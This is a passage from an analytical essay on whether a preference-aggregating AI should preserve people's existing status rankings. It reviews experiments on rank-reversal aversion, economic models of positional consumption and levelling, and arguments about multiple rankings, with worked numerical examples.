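That would settle the matter if the alternative were no AI at all, but the reader who made the proposal was comparing an egalitarian AI with a non-egalitarian one. If A can also get a longer life from an AI that serves people like A, the longer life is no reason for A to accept equality. The dispute about kings therefore rests on the wrong comparison. It matters more whether powerful people could build their own AI without help from anyone who would refuse to work on it.

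### How people treat other people's ranks

People may also want to preserve a ranking when their own rank is not at stake. *Rank reversal aversion inhibits redistribution across societies* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a redistribution game. According to The World's *Help thy neighbor — but only so much* (2017), more than 1,000 people from India, China and the United States, along with a group of Tibetan herders, looked at portraits of two strangers, one of whom always had a bigger pile of coins. They could accept or refuse a fixed transfer from the richer person to the poorer one.

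Mediavilla (2017) reports that 23.1% of people refused the transfer when it left the richer person ahead, and 55.2% refused when it put the poorer person ahead. The herders, who had little contact with markets, were exceptionally reluctant to reverse the order. Children disliked inequality by four or five but didn't object to reversals until six or seven. Xie and colleagues compare the aversion to reversals to the stable pecking orders of some animals, which reduce violence within the group.

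A transfer that reverses two people's ranks usually takes more money from the richer one, so participants might have objected to the size of the transfer rather than the reversal. *Neurocomputational evidence that conflicting prosocial motives guide distributive justice* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2022) separated these two motives. In one of its examples, a computer randomly gives one stranger ¥15 and another ¥3. The participant then chooses between a split of ¥14 and ¥4 and a more equal split, which is either ¥10 and ¥8, keeping the order, or ¥8 and ¥10, reversing it. Both of the more equal splits leave a gap of ¥2, but the reversal takes ¥7 from the richer person instead of ¥5.

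The 57 participants, all young adults, chose the more equal split 78% of the time when it kept the existing ranking and 38% when it reversed it. They were less willing to choose it when it took more from the richer person, but after accounting for that, a reversal still cut the odds of their choosing it by about 63%. Li and colleagues suggest that people treat both the reversal and the lost money as someone else's losses, and avoid them much as they would their own.

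These results support a weaker claim than the proposal. In both experiments, participants chose to narrow the gap about three-quarters of the time when the order stayed the same. Most of them would keep A above E, but not as far above. The computer in Li and colleagues' experiment had randomly handed out the money moments earlier, so the participants can't have been protecting anybody's achievements or plans.

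Brown and Cason (2025), in *Local inequality and own rank preferences*, found no reluctance to change other people's ranks. They put 192 students in groups of eight, with earnings from $6 to $20, and let each student move one sum between two other members of the group. The students moved money in about 90% of their choices, most often from the richest person to the poorest.

The findings may be compatible. Brown and Cason allowed transfers of at most $3.60, which would leave the richest person with $16.40 and the poorest with $9.60. Because earnings were $2 apart, each would move only one place, and the richest would still be well ahead of the poorest. In Xie and colleagues' reversals, the recipient ended up ahead of the person who had paid. People may dislike a transfer that reverses the order of payer and recipient but hardly mind one that moves either of them past a third person.

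People also seem to care less about the order of others when their own rank could change. Kim, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Self-interest overrides rank-reversal aversion in resource distribution*, gave 55 people second place out of three and asked them to accept or refuse transfers between the other two. The participants refused 35% of the transfers that would have put them last, and about 17% of the rest. Whether the other two changed places clearly affected participants' choices only when their own rank stayed the same. Fifteen people mainly protected their own rank, and twelve accepted nearly every transfer that reduced inequality.

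People low in a ranking can also resist changes to it. In *Last-place aversion*, Kuziemko and colleagues report that people who earned just above the minimum wage were the most likely to oppose raising it, perhaps because those below would catch up with them. Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2020), in *Last word not yet spoken*, repeated the laboratory part of that work and found no special aversion to last place. When they modified the design to keep ranks fixed from round to round, they found both that aversion and a general dislike of reversals at most ranks. A designer who bargains only with A may therefore overlook an objection from D.

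Even when people really do dislike reversals, their dislike is a preference about what other people get, so Dworkin would exclude it from the count, along with envy.

### Which ranking, and from what date?

Under the proposal, people who seized or inherited power keep it. Many people would object. In *Rank reversal aversion and fairness in hierarchies*, participants read twelve short stories about six imaginary hierarchies and were more willing to reverse ranks when the hierarchy seemed unfair. The experiments in *Are Individuals Luck Egalitarians?* support the same conclusion, though they concern money rather than rank. Participants gave losers 24.2 Swedish kronor more than winners when pure luck had decided the outcome, but only 12.5 more when the losers had chosen to gamble.

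A designer could protect only rank that people acquired fairly. Someone would then have to investigate how each person got their position, because the system could no longer just use the existing order. This restriction would also offer nothing to a dictator, whose cooperation the promise to preserve rank may have been meant to secure.

The order depends on the day the system records it. If the designers announce the date in advance, people will compete to rank high on that day. Suppose a ranking normally changes every year, so overtaking a rival brings one extra point for one year. If the order will last thirty years, the same success brings one point a year for thirty years and may be worth up to thirty times as much effort. Keeping the date secret prevents this competition, but people who are ill at the time may be left with a lower rank than they would otherwise have had.

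Averaging each person's rank over several years would reduce both problems. It would also fit a finding in *Reference Points and Redistributive Preferences* (Charité, Fisman and Kuziemko, 2015). People who were asked to set a tax rate for someone who had become rich through luck chose a lower rate if the luck had come five years earlier rather than one. They apparently thought that someone who had been rich for longer had more to lose.

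There is also no single ranking to keep. One person may run the town council and come last in the chess club. The system could try to preserve each order separately, but this can conflict with the other half of the proposal. Suppose E always loses to A at running because of untreated asthma. E's wish for healthy lungs is not positional, so the system should treat the asthma. If E then starts to win, the system can keep the old order only by rigging the races. That wouldn't satisfy A if A wants to be faster and not just to finish first.

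Goods that are partly positional raise a similar problem. Suppose A has a home of 200 square metres and E has one of 40. Doubling both homes widens the gap from 160 square metres to 320, adding 60 to both leaves it at 160, and enlarging only E's to 190 shrinks it to 10. All three policies preserve the ranking, so the system can't use an instruction to preserve it to decide how much space to give E.

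### People who arrive later

The argument that people feel a loss when they fall in a ranking doesn't cover children born after the system fixes the order, since they have no old rank to lose. If 2% of a group leaves each year at random and newcomers take their places, after 35 years about half the members will never have held a rank in the original order, and after a century 87% won't have. The argument from losses therefore weakens each year, even though the fixed order still keeps people at the bottom.

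Some evidence suggests that people protect an advantage less when its holder doesn't know about it. In *Reference points and redistributive preferences*, Charité, Fisman and colleagues (2022) asked participants to redistribute unequal, unearned sums between two strangers. Participants removed nearly all the inequality when the strangers didn't know what they had started with, but redistributed 20% less when the strangers did know. Newborn children, like the strangers in the first case, don't know what advantages they start with.

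However, newcomers get used to their places. Someone the system ranks second at twenty will have that rank to lose at thirty. The argument from losses can then apply again to each generation, but only because the system keeps creating the ranks it then protects. Telling newcomers from the start that their places are provisional might prevent this.

People at the bottom might even come to approve of a fixed ranking. *Antecedents and consequences of preferences for hierarchy in early childhood* (2025) reports three studies of 314 children aged 5 to 12. In the third, described in PsyPost's *Social dominance orientation emerges in early childhood independent of parental socialization*, the researchers randomly assigned children to a high-status or low-status group. Low-status children who believed their status was stable showed the strongest preference for hierarchy, which surprised the researchers.

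A possible explanation is that people who have to live with a system try to see it as fair. Columbia Business School's *Beyond Competence* offers the same explanation for employees who considered a promotion system fair because their supervisors had experience or education, even when the supervisors' competence was in doubt. The tendency was stronger among employees who felt they had little power. If an aggregator surveys E's successors thirty years after fixing a ranking and they approve of it, their approval is weak evidence that the ranking is good for them.

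### Bargaining power and welfare

A designer may accept all these objections and still need A's help. If A can block an AI that would improve everybody's health, agreeing to A's terms may be better for E than having no AI. That is a reason to accept the terms, but it doesn't show that they are fair, and it gives the designer no reason to concede more than A would settle for.

The argument also depends on who holds power, not on who would suffer. If A could no longer block the project, the case for protecting A's rank would disappear, even though A would mind falling just as much. If E owned the only power station, the same reasoning would support putting E first. A designer can write the bargain as a weighted sum by giving A's utility a larger weight, but that weight would reflect what A can threaten, and it would also apply to A's other wishes unless the designer limited it to rank.

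A also has to believe the promise. Once the AI is running, its designers no longer need A, so A has reason to demand a guarantee that nobody can cancel later. Such a guarantee would bind people not yet born. One participant in the discussion of Goetz's puzzle suggested that somebody might build the AI before powerful people paid attention to it. The promise would then be unnecessary, but a few designers would have imposed their choice on everybody else.

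*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* is more hopeful about bargaining. It mentions negotiation and trade as ways to build good compromises between conflicting values, and suggests that people's preferences outside morality are mostly about their own lives. Wishes for rank don't fit that description well, since A's wish to come first is also about everyone else's life. A and E can still trade, but one of them has to accept something other than rank.

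### Weaker forms of preserving

Narrowing the gaps without changing the order comes closest to what most participants chose in the redistribution experiments. A firm could keep its first and second grades but reduce the difference in pay between them. The status scores would stay the same, so this helps E only if E cares about the size of the gap or about the money. A loses part of A's lead, and the rest becomes easier to lose. Li and colleagues cite research in which rich people supported redistribution less in regions where incomes were more equal and their ranks were therefore easier to overturn. Each narrowing might therefore make the next one harder to agree on.

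Another option is to leave existing members in their places and change the rules only for newcomers. Suppose F and G join the five, and the system treats them as equals. It still has to decide where they rank relative to the original five.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before F and G join | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | – | 2 |
| F and G tie at the bottom | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
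| F and G tie with C | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the newcomers, F and G, go to the bottom, every existing member gains two points, and F and G are disadvantaged by a hierarchy they had no part in creating. If they tie with C, nobody's score falls, but the average rises from 2 to 3, so D and E are each a point further below it. The rule protects people who already rank high, but the group becomes equal only as fast as those people leave, which could take centuries if the AI greatly extends their lives.

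A system can also phase in a change for everybody, which gives the employee with fifteen years' seniority time to make new plans. It is less clear whether this reduces the pain of falling. Suppose A has to fall by two points and each fall hurts for two years. With a constant loss weight, two falls of one point, two years apart, hurt as much in total as a single fall of two. If the pain grows with the square of the fall, the single fall causes 4 units of pain a year for two years, or 8 in total, while the two smaller falls cause 1 unit a year for four years, or 4. But if each further point hurts less than the one before, as on Kahneman and Tversky's curve, the two smaller falls hurt more. Phasing in the change also makes D and E wait longer for their full gains.

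Finally, the system can level the ranking and use other goods to compensate those who fall. At λ = 2, A and B feel the 3 points they lose as a loss of 6, so they need other goods worth 6 to be no worse off, 4 for A and 2 for B. D and E gain only 3, so they would give up goods worth at most 3, and only 1.5 if they also felt giving them up as a loss. The shortfall is at least 3, or (λ − 1)*M* in general, and has to come from somewhere else. An AI that creates a lot of new wealth could cover it easily. If A and B miss their old ranks for two years, they need goods worth 6 in each of those years, but none after that.

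The form of compensation also matters, because giving A a bigger house would partly restore the advantage that levelling had removed. In a large group, if A receives 6 in a good with a degree of positionality of 0.4, other people lose almost 2.4 in relative standing. If the degree is 0.1, which is plausible for health or safety, they lose about 0.6.

A has an obvious reason to exaggerate the old rank's value, and some people may not want to sell at any price. Paying a dictator to give up power is also hard to defend as justice. Still, if the payment ended the dictatorship ten years sooner, the people at the bottom might be glad of it, even if they thought the dictator deserved nothing.

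## Narrowing the differences in rank

Compensating people for a lower rank is worthwhile only if a flatter ranking is better than a steep one. Measuring gains and losses from the group average makes a flatter ranking look better, but that method has a preference for equality built in. Some economists and philosophers defend levelling without assuming that equality is good in itself. Others have found that levelling incomes can make people compete harder for status.

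### Planners who agree to equalise

A planner who cares only about total welfare might still level incomes if people hated being poorer than others. Stark, Falniowski and Jakubek (2017), in *Consensus Income Distribution*, ask how strong that feeling has to be. In their model, a person with income *x* has utility

$$u = (1-\beta)x - \beta R$$

where *R* measures how far the person is behind. To find *R*, one adds up the amounts by which richer people's incomes exceed the person's own, and divides by the size of the population. β is the weight that people put on being behind. The planner chooses incomes to maximise

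$$W = \sum_i \frac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

A higher α means the planner cares more about inequality. At α = 0 the formula is the plain total of everyone's utility. At α = 1 economists replace the formula with a sum of logarithms, which gives extra weight to people with low utility, and as α grows without limit only the worst-off person matters. When income is redistributed, only part of what the rich give up reaches the poor.

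Suppose A has 100, E has 28, and 80% of any money taken from A reaches E. Taking 40 from A leaves both with 60.

| Planner | Takes from A if β = 0.1 | Takes from A if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up utilities (α = 0) | 0 | 40 |
| Adds up logarithms (α = 1) | 36.7 | 40 |
| Looks only at the worst-off | 40 | 40 |

The three planners disagree at β = 0.1 but all choose equality at β = 0.3, even though it destroys 8 of the 128 that A and E had between them.

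The planner who adds up utilities has the least reason to equalise. Each £1 taken from A destroys 20p, but it also narrows the gap by £1.80, which lowers E's *R* by 90p. The transfer raises total utility when 0.9β is more than 0.2(1 − β), which means a β above about 0.18. If only half the money reached E, β would have to be above 0.4. Planners with a higher α give E extra weight, so they equalise whenever this one does.

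The agreement depends on the model's strong assumption that people hate being behind but get nothing from being ahead. If A enjoyed the lead half as much as E minded the shortfall (λ = 2), the threshold would rise from 0.18 to 0.31. If A enjoyed it just as much, the two feelings would cancel and the planner who adds up utilities would never give anything up to equalise. A planner who excludes wishes about relative standing sets β to 0, which makes the planners disagree again.

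### Taking from the top

Critics of equality object that it can favour harming some people without benefiting anyone. For example, blinding everyone who can see would make a society more equal in eyesight without helping anyone who is blind. Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. Brighouse and Swift reply in *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006) that positional goods are different, because taking some from people at the top improves the absolute position of people below them.

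Suppose A and E apply for the same job, and the employer hires whoever has studied longer. A has four years of university and E has three, so A is certain to get the job. If the university abolishes the fourth year, each has a 50% chance. E has learned nothing new, but E's degree is now worth more. Someone who thinks equality has no value in itself can still count this as a benefit to E.

Whether the argument works for status depends on how people feel about ties. If a tie is worth half a point, bringing A down to B's level takes half a point from A and gives it to B. But under the other rule, which counts people at the same level as if they ranked above, A drops from 4 to 3 and B stays at 3. A loses and nobody gains, so the levelling-down objection applies in full. Before tying two people at the top, a designer should find out whether the person in second would enjoy sharing first place,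 or whether sharing would spoil it for both.

Most positional goods are also useful in other ways. If A's fourth year would have made A a better doctor, abolishing it helps E get the job but harms future patients. Even when the good is purely positional, A loses what E gains, so levelling still requires a reason to prefer E's gain. One such reason is priority, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

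Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, asks whether positional goods are a reason to favor equality or only to give priority to the worse off. The two views can conflict. Suppose E has given up medicine and is now one of A's patients. If A's extra training does E more good than harm, someone who believes in priority will keep the training, whereas someone who believes in equality has at least one reason to remove it.

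For pure status, the two views lead to the same outcome. The scores of A to E average 2, so the lowest score cannot be above 2, and it reaches 2 only when everyone ties. With education, housing or money, though, a system that shrinks gaps may choose quite differently from one that raises the lowest position.

### Equal shares, equal means and taking turns

An airline that wants to treat its passengers more equally could put them all in one boarding group, which would remove the ranking. It could also keep the ranking but give each passenger the same number of points to bid for an early place, or let a different group board first each day.

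Giving people equal means leaves the ranking in place and can intensify the competition for it. Suppose A has ten spare hours a week to prepare for a contest and E has four, and whoever prepares longer wins. A can be sure of winning with just over four hours, so E has little reason to try. If each has seven hours, either can be beaten if they prepare for less than seven. The contest is fairer, but together they may now spend fourteen hours a week on it instead of about four.

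*Which Inequality?* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2010) studies a tournament in which people start with unequal endowments, such as talent or inherited wealth, and receive unequal rewards according to their rank. It finds that more unequal rewards hurt most people by pushing them into greater effort, while more unequal endowments benefit people in the middle. If wasted effort is the main worry, making first place less valuable is therefore better than giving everyone the same means of winning it. Someone who thinks everybody deserves a fair chance at first place will still want equal means.

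Taking turns suits positions that only one person can hold, such as the chair of a committee. Suppose that each year whoever is first among A to E drops to last, and the other four move up one place. After five years everyone has held every place once, with an average score of 2, the same as if they had tied throughout. But each year four people gain a point and one loses four. At λ = 2, counted from last year's rank, the felt total is 4 − 8 = −4 every year, or −20 over the five years. Levelling the original ranking gives a one-time total of −3. Taking turns doesn't help when scores are measured against the group average either, because a strict order totals −3 whoever is at the top.

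A designer can spread this loss over more years but can't avoid it. To hold every place and return to the start, each person has to climb at least four points and fall at least four, so five people must lose at least 20 points between them in every cycle. If two pairs of neighbours swap places each year, the full cycle takes ten years and the felt total is −2 a year instead of −4. The smaller steps also help if one long fall hurts more than several short ones.

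All of this assumes that people compare their rank with last year's. In other models, such as one by Kőszegi and Rabin, people compare what they get with what they expected. If they do, a rota that everyone knows in advance causes no sense of loss. That seems plausible for at least some positions. Few people think less of a country when its six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union ends.

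### Closer incomes and harder competition

Hopkins and Kornienko's *Running to Keep in the Same Place* (2004) gives a reason to doubt that levelling incomes would calm competition over status. In their model, people care about their rank in spending on one visible good, and they all spend too much on it. When incomes are closer together, so is spending, and a person who spends a little more can overtake more people. If five people spend 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on their cars, an extra 7 leaves the lowest spender in last place. If they spend 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34, an extra 7 moves the lowest spender from last to second.

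A simplified version of the model shows who gains and who loses. Suppose a person's well-being is the money left after status spending, multiplied by 1 + *r*, where *r* is the share of people who spend less on status. In equilibrium, richer people spend more on status, so *r* is also the share of people with lower incomes. The poorest person has nobody to stay ahead of and spends nothing on status. Moving up from there, each extra pound of income adds 1 + *r* to well-being, because a person could simply keep the pound. If incomes run evenly from 10 to 50, adding up these gains gives

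$$10 + 40r + 20r^2$$

and if they run evenly from 20 to 40, it gives

$$20 + 20r + 10r^2$$

The average income is 30 in both cases. The table shows what happens to people at different ranks when the range of incomes narrows.

| Share of people below | Income | Status spending | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 → 20 | 0 → 0 | 10.0 → 20.0 |
| 25% | 20 → 25 | 3.0 → 4.5 | 21.3 → 25.6 |
| 45% | 28 → 29 | 5.9 → 7.6 | 32.1 → 31.0 |
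| 50% | 30 → 30 | 6.7 → 8.3 | 35.0 → 32.5 |
| 75% | 40 → 35 | 10.7 → 11.8 | 51.3 → 40.6 |
| 100% | 50 → 40 | 15.0 → 15.0 | 70.0 → 50.0 |

The poorest 41% are better off. People between them and the middle have higher incomes but are worse off, because they spend more than the extra money on defending their rank. Hopkins and Kornienko report the same pattern in *Status, Affluence, and Inequality*. When the lowest incomes rise, the poorest gain, but competition increases and people in the middle can lose even if their own incomes also rise.

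Average status spending in the example rises from 6.9 to 8.1, and average well-being falls from 36.7 to 33.3. About half of that fall comes from multiplying money by status, not from competition. The multiplication makes a pound do more good for people who already rank high.

Hopkins and Kornienko's 2004 paper concludes that the poor are worse off in a more equal society, which seems to contradict the first two rows of the table. The paper compares people with the same income in the two societies, whereas the table compares the same person before and after levelling. Someone with an income of 25 has a well-being of 27.8 in the unequal society and 25.6 in the equal one, so equality does hurt at a given low income. But the person who has 25 after levelling had only 20 before. A designer deciding what to do for actual people should follow them through the change, and on that comparison the poorest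 gain.

*Inequality, Status, and Consumption* (2016) reports five experiments that support the idea that equality makes overtaking easier. People in the lowest tier became more satisfied when income or possessions were distributed more equally, but those who chose to spend also gained more ranks, because they passed the people clustered in the middle. Equality increased spending on things like branded clothing when people felt competitive. It reduced spending when they felt cooperative or when the goods were unconnected with status. An aggregator that levels incomes might therefore get different results in a sales team and in a group of friends.

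The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson expects levelling to reduce competition through spending. In Cato Unbound's *One More Round on Conspicuous Consumption* (2009), she argues that when incomes are closer, people of every class find it harder to stand out by spending alone. They also see more clearly what others sacrifice to keep up appearances, which makes the effort look foolish, and they may seek distinction in something more worthwhile. Hopkins and Kornienko's model can't test this, because people in it have only one way to compete. If Anderson is right, the extra spending in the table might be a temporary effect of levelling.

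### When the size of the gap matters

In a model where people care only about rank, being outspent by a neighbour by £1 is as bad as being outspent by £1,000. *Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins, 2021) works out what changes if people care about the size of the gap. A person's *relative deprivation* is the average amount by which others outspend them on visible goods, counting zero for anyone who spends less. Their *relative advantage* is the average amount by which they outspend others, counting zero for anyone who spends more.

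Suppose five people spend 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The middle person is 10 and 20 behind the two above, so their relative deprivation is (10 + 20) ÷ 5 = 6, and their relative advantage over the two below is also 6. If the amounts narrow to 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40, both fall to 3. Whether this is good for the middle person depends on whether they compare themselves more with the people above them or the people below.

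| What the middle person cares about | Before | After | Effect of narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being behind people above | −6 | −3 | +3 |
| Being ahead of people below | +6 | +3 | −3 |
| Both equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hopkins's results follow this pattern even though people in the model can change how much they spend. If people compare themselves only with those who are richer, then at most income levels, and possibly all, they are worse off than people with the same income in a more equal society. If they compare themselves only with those who are poorer, the poor are better off in the more unequal society, much as in the model of rank. If they compare themselves with the average, inequality makes no difference as long as the average income stays the same. Hopkins proves these results for one form of utility. The harm to people who compare themselves with the richer comes mostly from the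 discomfort of seeing larger gaps. The rich spend more on display in the unequal society, but the poor don't necessarily copy them.

So levelling incomes is a better idea if people mostly compare themselves with those above them and mind the size of the gap. There is some evidence for the first of these. Hopkins cites a study of consumption by Drechsel-Grau and Schmid that found only upward comparisons, and in Card and colleagues' experiment only the lower-paid employees minded learning what their colleagues earned. But Hopkins knows of perhaps one paper that directly tests whether people care about their rank or the size of the gap, and it found that a mixture of both fitted best.

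Who would benefit from limits on status spending also depends on whether people compare themselves only with those above them or with those below them too. If people enjoy being ahead and dislike being behind, everybody would be better off with some lower level of spending at each income. If they only dislike being behind, the richest person has nobody to envy and already spends the amount that suits them best, so any limit makes them worse off. Hopkins compares the rich in this case to a factory that pollutes a river and suffers no ill effects itself. The corrective tax on status spending would then be partly a transfer from the rich to everyone else.

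### Matching the neighbours

Bramoullé and Ghiglino (2024), in *Status Consumption in Networks*, find that loss aversion gives levelling another way to backfire. People in their model divide their income between ordinary goods and a status good. Each person compares their own status spending, *y*, with the average among the people they know, *ȳ*. What the spending is worth to them is

$$y + k(y - \bar{y})$$

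where *k* is larger for someone below the average than for someone above it. In their worked example, *k* is 1 below the average and 0.25 above it, and well-being is the square root of this amount multiplied by spending on ordinary goods.

An extra pound on status is then worth 2 to someone who is behind but only 1.25 to someone who is ahead. Someone level with their neighbours therefore has a strong reason not to spend less and a much weaker reason to spend more. For an income of *w*, the best choice is as follows.

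| Neighbours' average status spending | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.56*w* | 0.5*w* + 0.1*ȳ*, which is more than they spend |
| Between 0.56*w* and 0.67*w* | Exactly what they spend |
| Above 0.67*w* | 0.5*w* + 0.25*ȳ*, which is less than they spend |

Nobody in the model wants to conform for its own sake. But if incomes are close enough for everyone's middle range to overlap, they all end up spending the same amount on status. That amount can be anywhere in the overlap, since nobody wants to be the only one to change. If incomes are too far apart, the only outcome is that the richest spend more than the people they know and the poorest spend less.

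Bramoullé and Ghiglino's example has one person with an income of 10 who knows five people with incomes of 22. The five compare themselves only with the poor person. Equalising incomes gives all six people 20, and they can then settle on any level of status spending between 11.11 and 13.33. The table also includes a partial redistribution that closes 71% of the income gap, which is just enough for everyone to match each other's status spending.

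| Incomes | Status spending, poor person | Status spending, each of the others | Well-being, poor person | Well-being, each of the others | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 22 | 7.95 | 11.80 | 2.90 | 11.41 | 59.95 |
| 17.1 and 20.6 | 11.43 | 11.43 | 8.08 | 10.22 | 59.19 |
| All 20, lowest spending | 11.11 | 11.11 | 9.94 | 9.94 | 59.63 |
| All 20, highest spending | 13.33 | 13.33 | 9.43 | 9.43 | 56.57 |

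Complete equality lowers the total in every case, by 0.5% to 5.6%. Average status spending, which was 11.15 before the change, stays about the same or rises by up to a fifth. Bramoullé and Ghiglino report a much lower figure of 34.40 for the worst total, but their own formulas give 56.57.

The lower total is a rather weak argument against equality. The poor person's well-being more than triples, and a planner who gave substantial priority to the worst-off would accept the change. The formula also treats a pound as worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one, which removes the usual reason for redistribution. If nobody compared themselves with anyone else, the total would be 60 under either distribution.

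The total for the unequal society is so close to 60 because it includes the pleasure of being ahead. The poor person loses 2.1 from comparison, and the other five together gain almost as much from outspending someone with less than half their income. A planner who excludes wishes for status and counts only the goods themselves gets a total of 58.9 for the unequal society. For that planner, equalising is an improvement only if people settle on status spending below about 11.9.

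The partial redistribution avoids this uncertainty, because 11.43 is the only level of status spending at which everyone matches. But the poor person spends as much on status as the others with 17% less income. That leaves them 38% less for ordinary goods, which in real life might be food and heating.

How close do incomes have to be for people to match? If people would spend a share σ of their income on ordinary goods when nobody compares, the highest income can be at most

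$$\frac{1 - \sigma\,\dfrac{k_G}{1+k_G}}{1 - \sigma\,\dfrac{k_L}{1+k_L}}$$

times the lowest, where *k*ₗ is the weight on being behind and *k*ɢ the weight on being ahead. In the example this is 0.9 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2. But the example makes being behind count four times as much as being ahead, which is a good deal more than the range of 1 to 2 that seems plausible for λ. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the limit falls to 1.11. Only the highest and lowest incomes matter, so a single very rich person is enough to stop everyone from matching. Few real societies are anywhere near this equal, but a team of colleagues on the same pay scale might be.

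The people also have to be connected, at least through acquaintances of acquaintances. Bramoullé and Ghiglino give another example with three people who have incomes of 10 and three who have incomes of 20. While the two groups have no contact, each settles on its own level of status spending, which is at most 6.88 in the poor group. If one poor person and one rich person start comparing themselves with each other, everyone in the poor group spends more than that. The poor person with the rich acquaintance spends 7.42, and their well-being falls from between 4.64 and 4.98 to 4.26.

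A preference aggregator could prevent much of the harm from matching. Once all six people have an income of 20, they can settle at spending 11.11 each as easily as 13.33, and they would all prefer 11.11. If they trust the system, it only has to suggest 11.11, because nobody gains by departing from it when the others comply. They would be better off still if each spent 10, but a suggestion wouldn't be enough to keep them there, because when everyone else spends 10, the best response is to spend 11.

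## Changing how many rankings there are and who sees them

Equalising A to E within one ranking still leaves them only ten points of status to share. A designer could instead give them more rankings, or change who can see where everybody stands. The writer Will Wilkinson argues that the supply of status has no real limit because, although each race has only one winner, the number of races is unlimited. The more kinds of race there are, the more likely everybody is to do well in one. His examples include hobbies, churches and musical genres, where people can excel by different standards. He concludes that governments need not do anything about the supposed harm of status competition.

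### Two people and two rankings

Suppose A and B both play chess and both run. The winner of each contest gets 1 point and the loser gets 0. A values a point in chess at 3 and a point in running at 1, and B values them the other way round.

| Outcome | Points, A and B | Value to A | Value to B | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins both | 2 and 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B wins both | 0 and 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
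| A wins chess, B wins running | 1 and 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A wins running, B wins chess | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Every row has two points, so critics are right that many small fixed-sum contests still have a fixed sum. But the value of those points ranges from 2 to 6, and is highest when each person wins the contest they care about more. Some conflict remains, since A would still rather win both.

For a ranking of *n* people, let *s* be a person's score and *w* the value they put on each point. Then

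$$\sum_i w_i s_i = n\,\bar{w}\,\bar{s} + n\,\mathrm{Cov}(w, s)$$

The average score is fixed, so the first term is the same no matter who comes first. The covariance in the second term is positive when the people who care most about the ranking tend to rank high. For chess, the first term is 2, and the second is +1 if A wins and −1 if B wins.

The first term can mislead an aggregator because it grows whenever people start to care about another ranking, even one that makes half of them miserable. Measuring each person's position from the average removes this term. If A wins at chess and B wins at running, each is half a point above average in the contest they win and half a point below in the other. Suppose each values a point at 3 in the contest they win and at 1 in the other. With λ = 2, each has a net gain of 0.5 × 3 − 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If they valued a point in either contest at 2, each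 would have a net loss of 1.

The requirement is stricter for five people with five rankings. Suppose each person comes first in their favourite ranking and second, third, fourth and fifth once each in the others. At λ = 2, they gain on balance only if their favourite matters to them more than 2.5 times as much as each other ranking.

A sceptic in the discussion of Goetz's puzzle doubted that people can choose which rankings to care about, since if they could stop caring about one, they could presumably stop caring about all of them. Wilkinson accepts that switching is very hard but thinks it is possible. His argument also doesn't need much switching, because people already care about different things. An AI system could help A find a chess club without trying to make A care less about running, a change Goetz would call correcting A's values.

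### Is there a ranking of rankings?

Farrell (2006), in *Class, Flatus, Parties*, objects that everyone knows some rankings count for more than others. A world-class Scrabble player impresses other Scrabble players, whereas a world-class footballer gets invited to parties. An office worker whose colleagues despise him still minds being despised, even if he is a master of an online game at night.

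To include this objection in the example, suppose A and B also compare incomes, and each values being ahead at 3. This ranking adds 3 to the total whoever is ahead, and the person behind gets nothing from it. Success at chess or running may console that person, but it would do so much less if each valued being ahead in income at 30 instead of 3.

Wilkinson replies that he means status as people experience it, not fame. The quarterback of a champion high-school team in a Texas town feels he is at the top, and a far more famous professional doesn't change that, because the two are never in the same room. Wilkinson also thinks there is no answer to whether a star quarterback ranks above the Chief Justice of the United States. Sanchez (2006), in *A Hierarchy of Hierarchies*, grants that some kinds of success bring wider recognition than others, but remembers a school where each clique considered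 itself the coolest.

Replying to readers, Farrell conceded that there is no single status ranking that everybody knows and accepts. He still held that new rankings could make everyone happy only if the rankings were unconnected. The gamer in his example would be happier if people in bars were impressed by his success, as Farrell believes they are to some extent in South Korea. Farrell's weaker claim is enough to refute the idea that conflict over status can disappear, but it leaves open how much new rankings reduce the conflict. That depends on how far people's concerns differ.

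### When more rankings help

More rankings help when different people do well in different rankings, when enough people recognise each one, and when access to other things everybody needs doesn't depend on any particular one.

The share of people in the top tenth of at least one ranking depends on how many rankings there are and whether the same people do well in all of them. With one ranking, the share is 10%. With seven unrelated rankings it is 52%, and with 22 it is 90%. If the same people come top every time, it stays at 10%. Guzey warns in *Hierarchies of Status* that success in one hierarchy may be strongly correlated with success in others. Even with 22 unrelated rankings, 90% of people will also be in the bottom tenth of at least one, so they need to be able to dismiss a low ranking.

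A ranking can be too small to gain recognition. One of Farrell's readers played Go, a board game with about 10,000 active American players at the time, and reported that players complained there were too few of them to establish the game. A very small ranking may also mean less to the people at the top of it. If 1,000 people split into 100 groups of ten, there are 100 first places instead of one, but each winner is ahead of nine people instead of 999. The total status score, which counts how many people each person outranks, drops from 499,500 to 4,500. If people care only about the share of their group that ranks below them, the average is one half either way. A designer would need to know whether people care about the number or the share below them before dividing a large leaderboard into small ones.

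Some rankings also bring rewards that other rankings can't replace. Wolff, in *Equality and Hierarchy*, separates hierarchies of esteem, which bring only praise or admiration, from hierarchies of status, which bring different rewards. Wilkinson's argument fits hierarchies of esteem much better. Another of Farrell's readers pointed out that people want houses in beautiful places because the places are beautiful, so a chess title can't make up for being outbid by a richer buyer. Employers can't always create more of a desirable post, either. Drissen notes that a team could divide up its leader's tasks, but the leadership is attractive partly because only one person has it.

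### Villages that look down on each other

The ten points for A to E also depend on people agreeing about who is above whom. In *Parallel Status Hierarchies*, jefftk (2018) imagines villages that each rank even their lowest member above all outsiders. Agreement within each village is enough for this to work.

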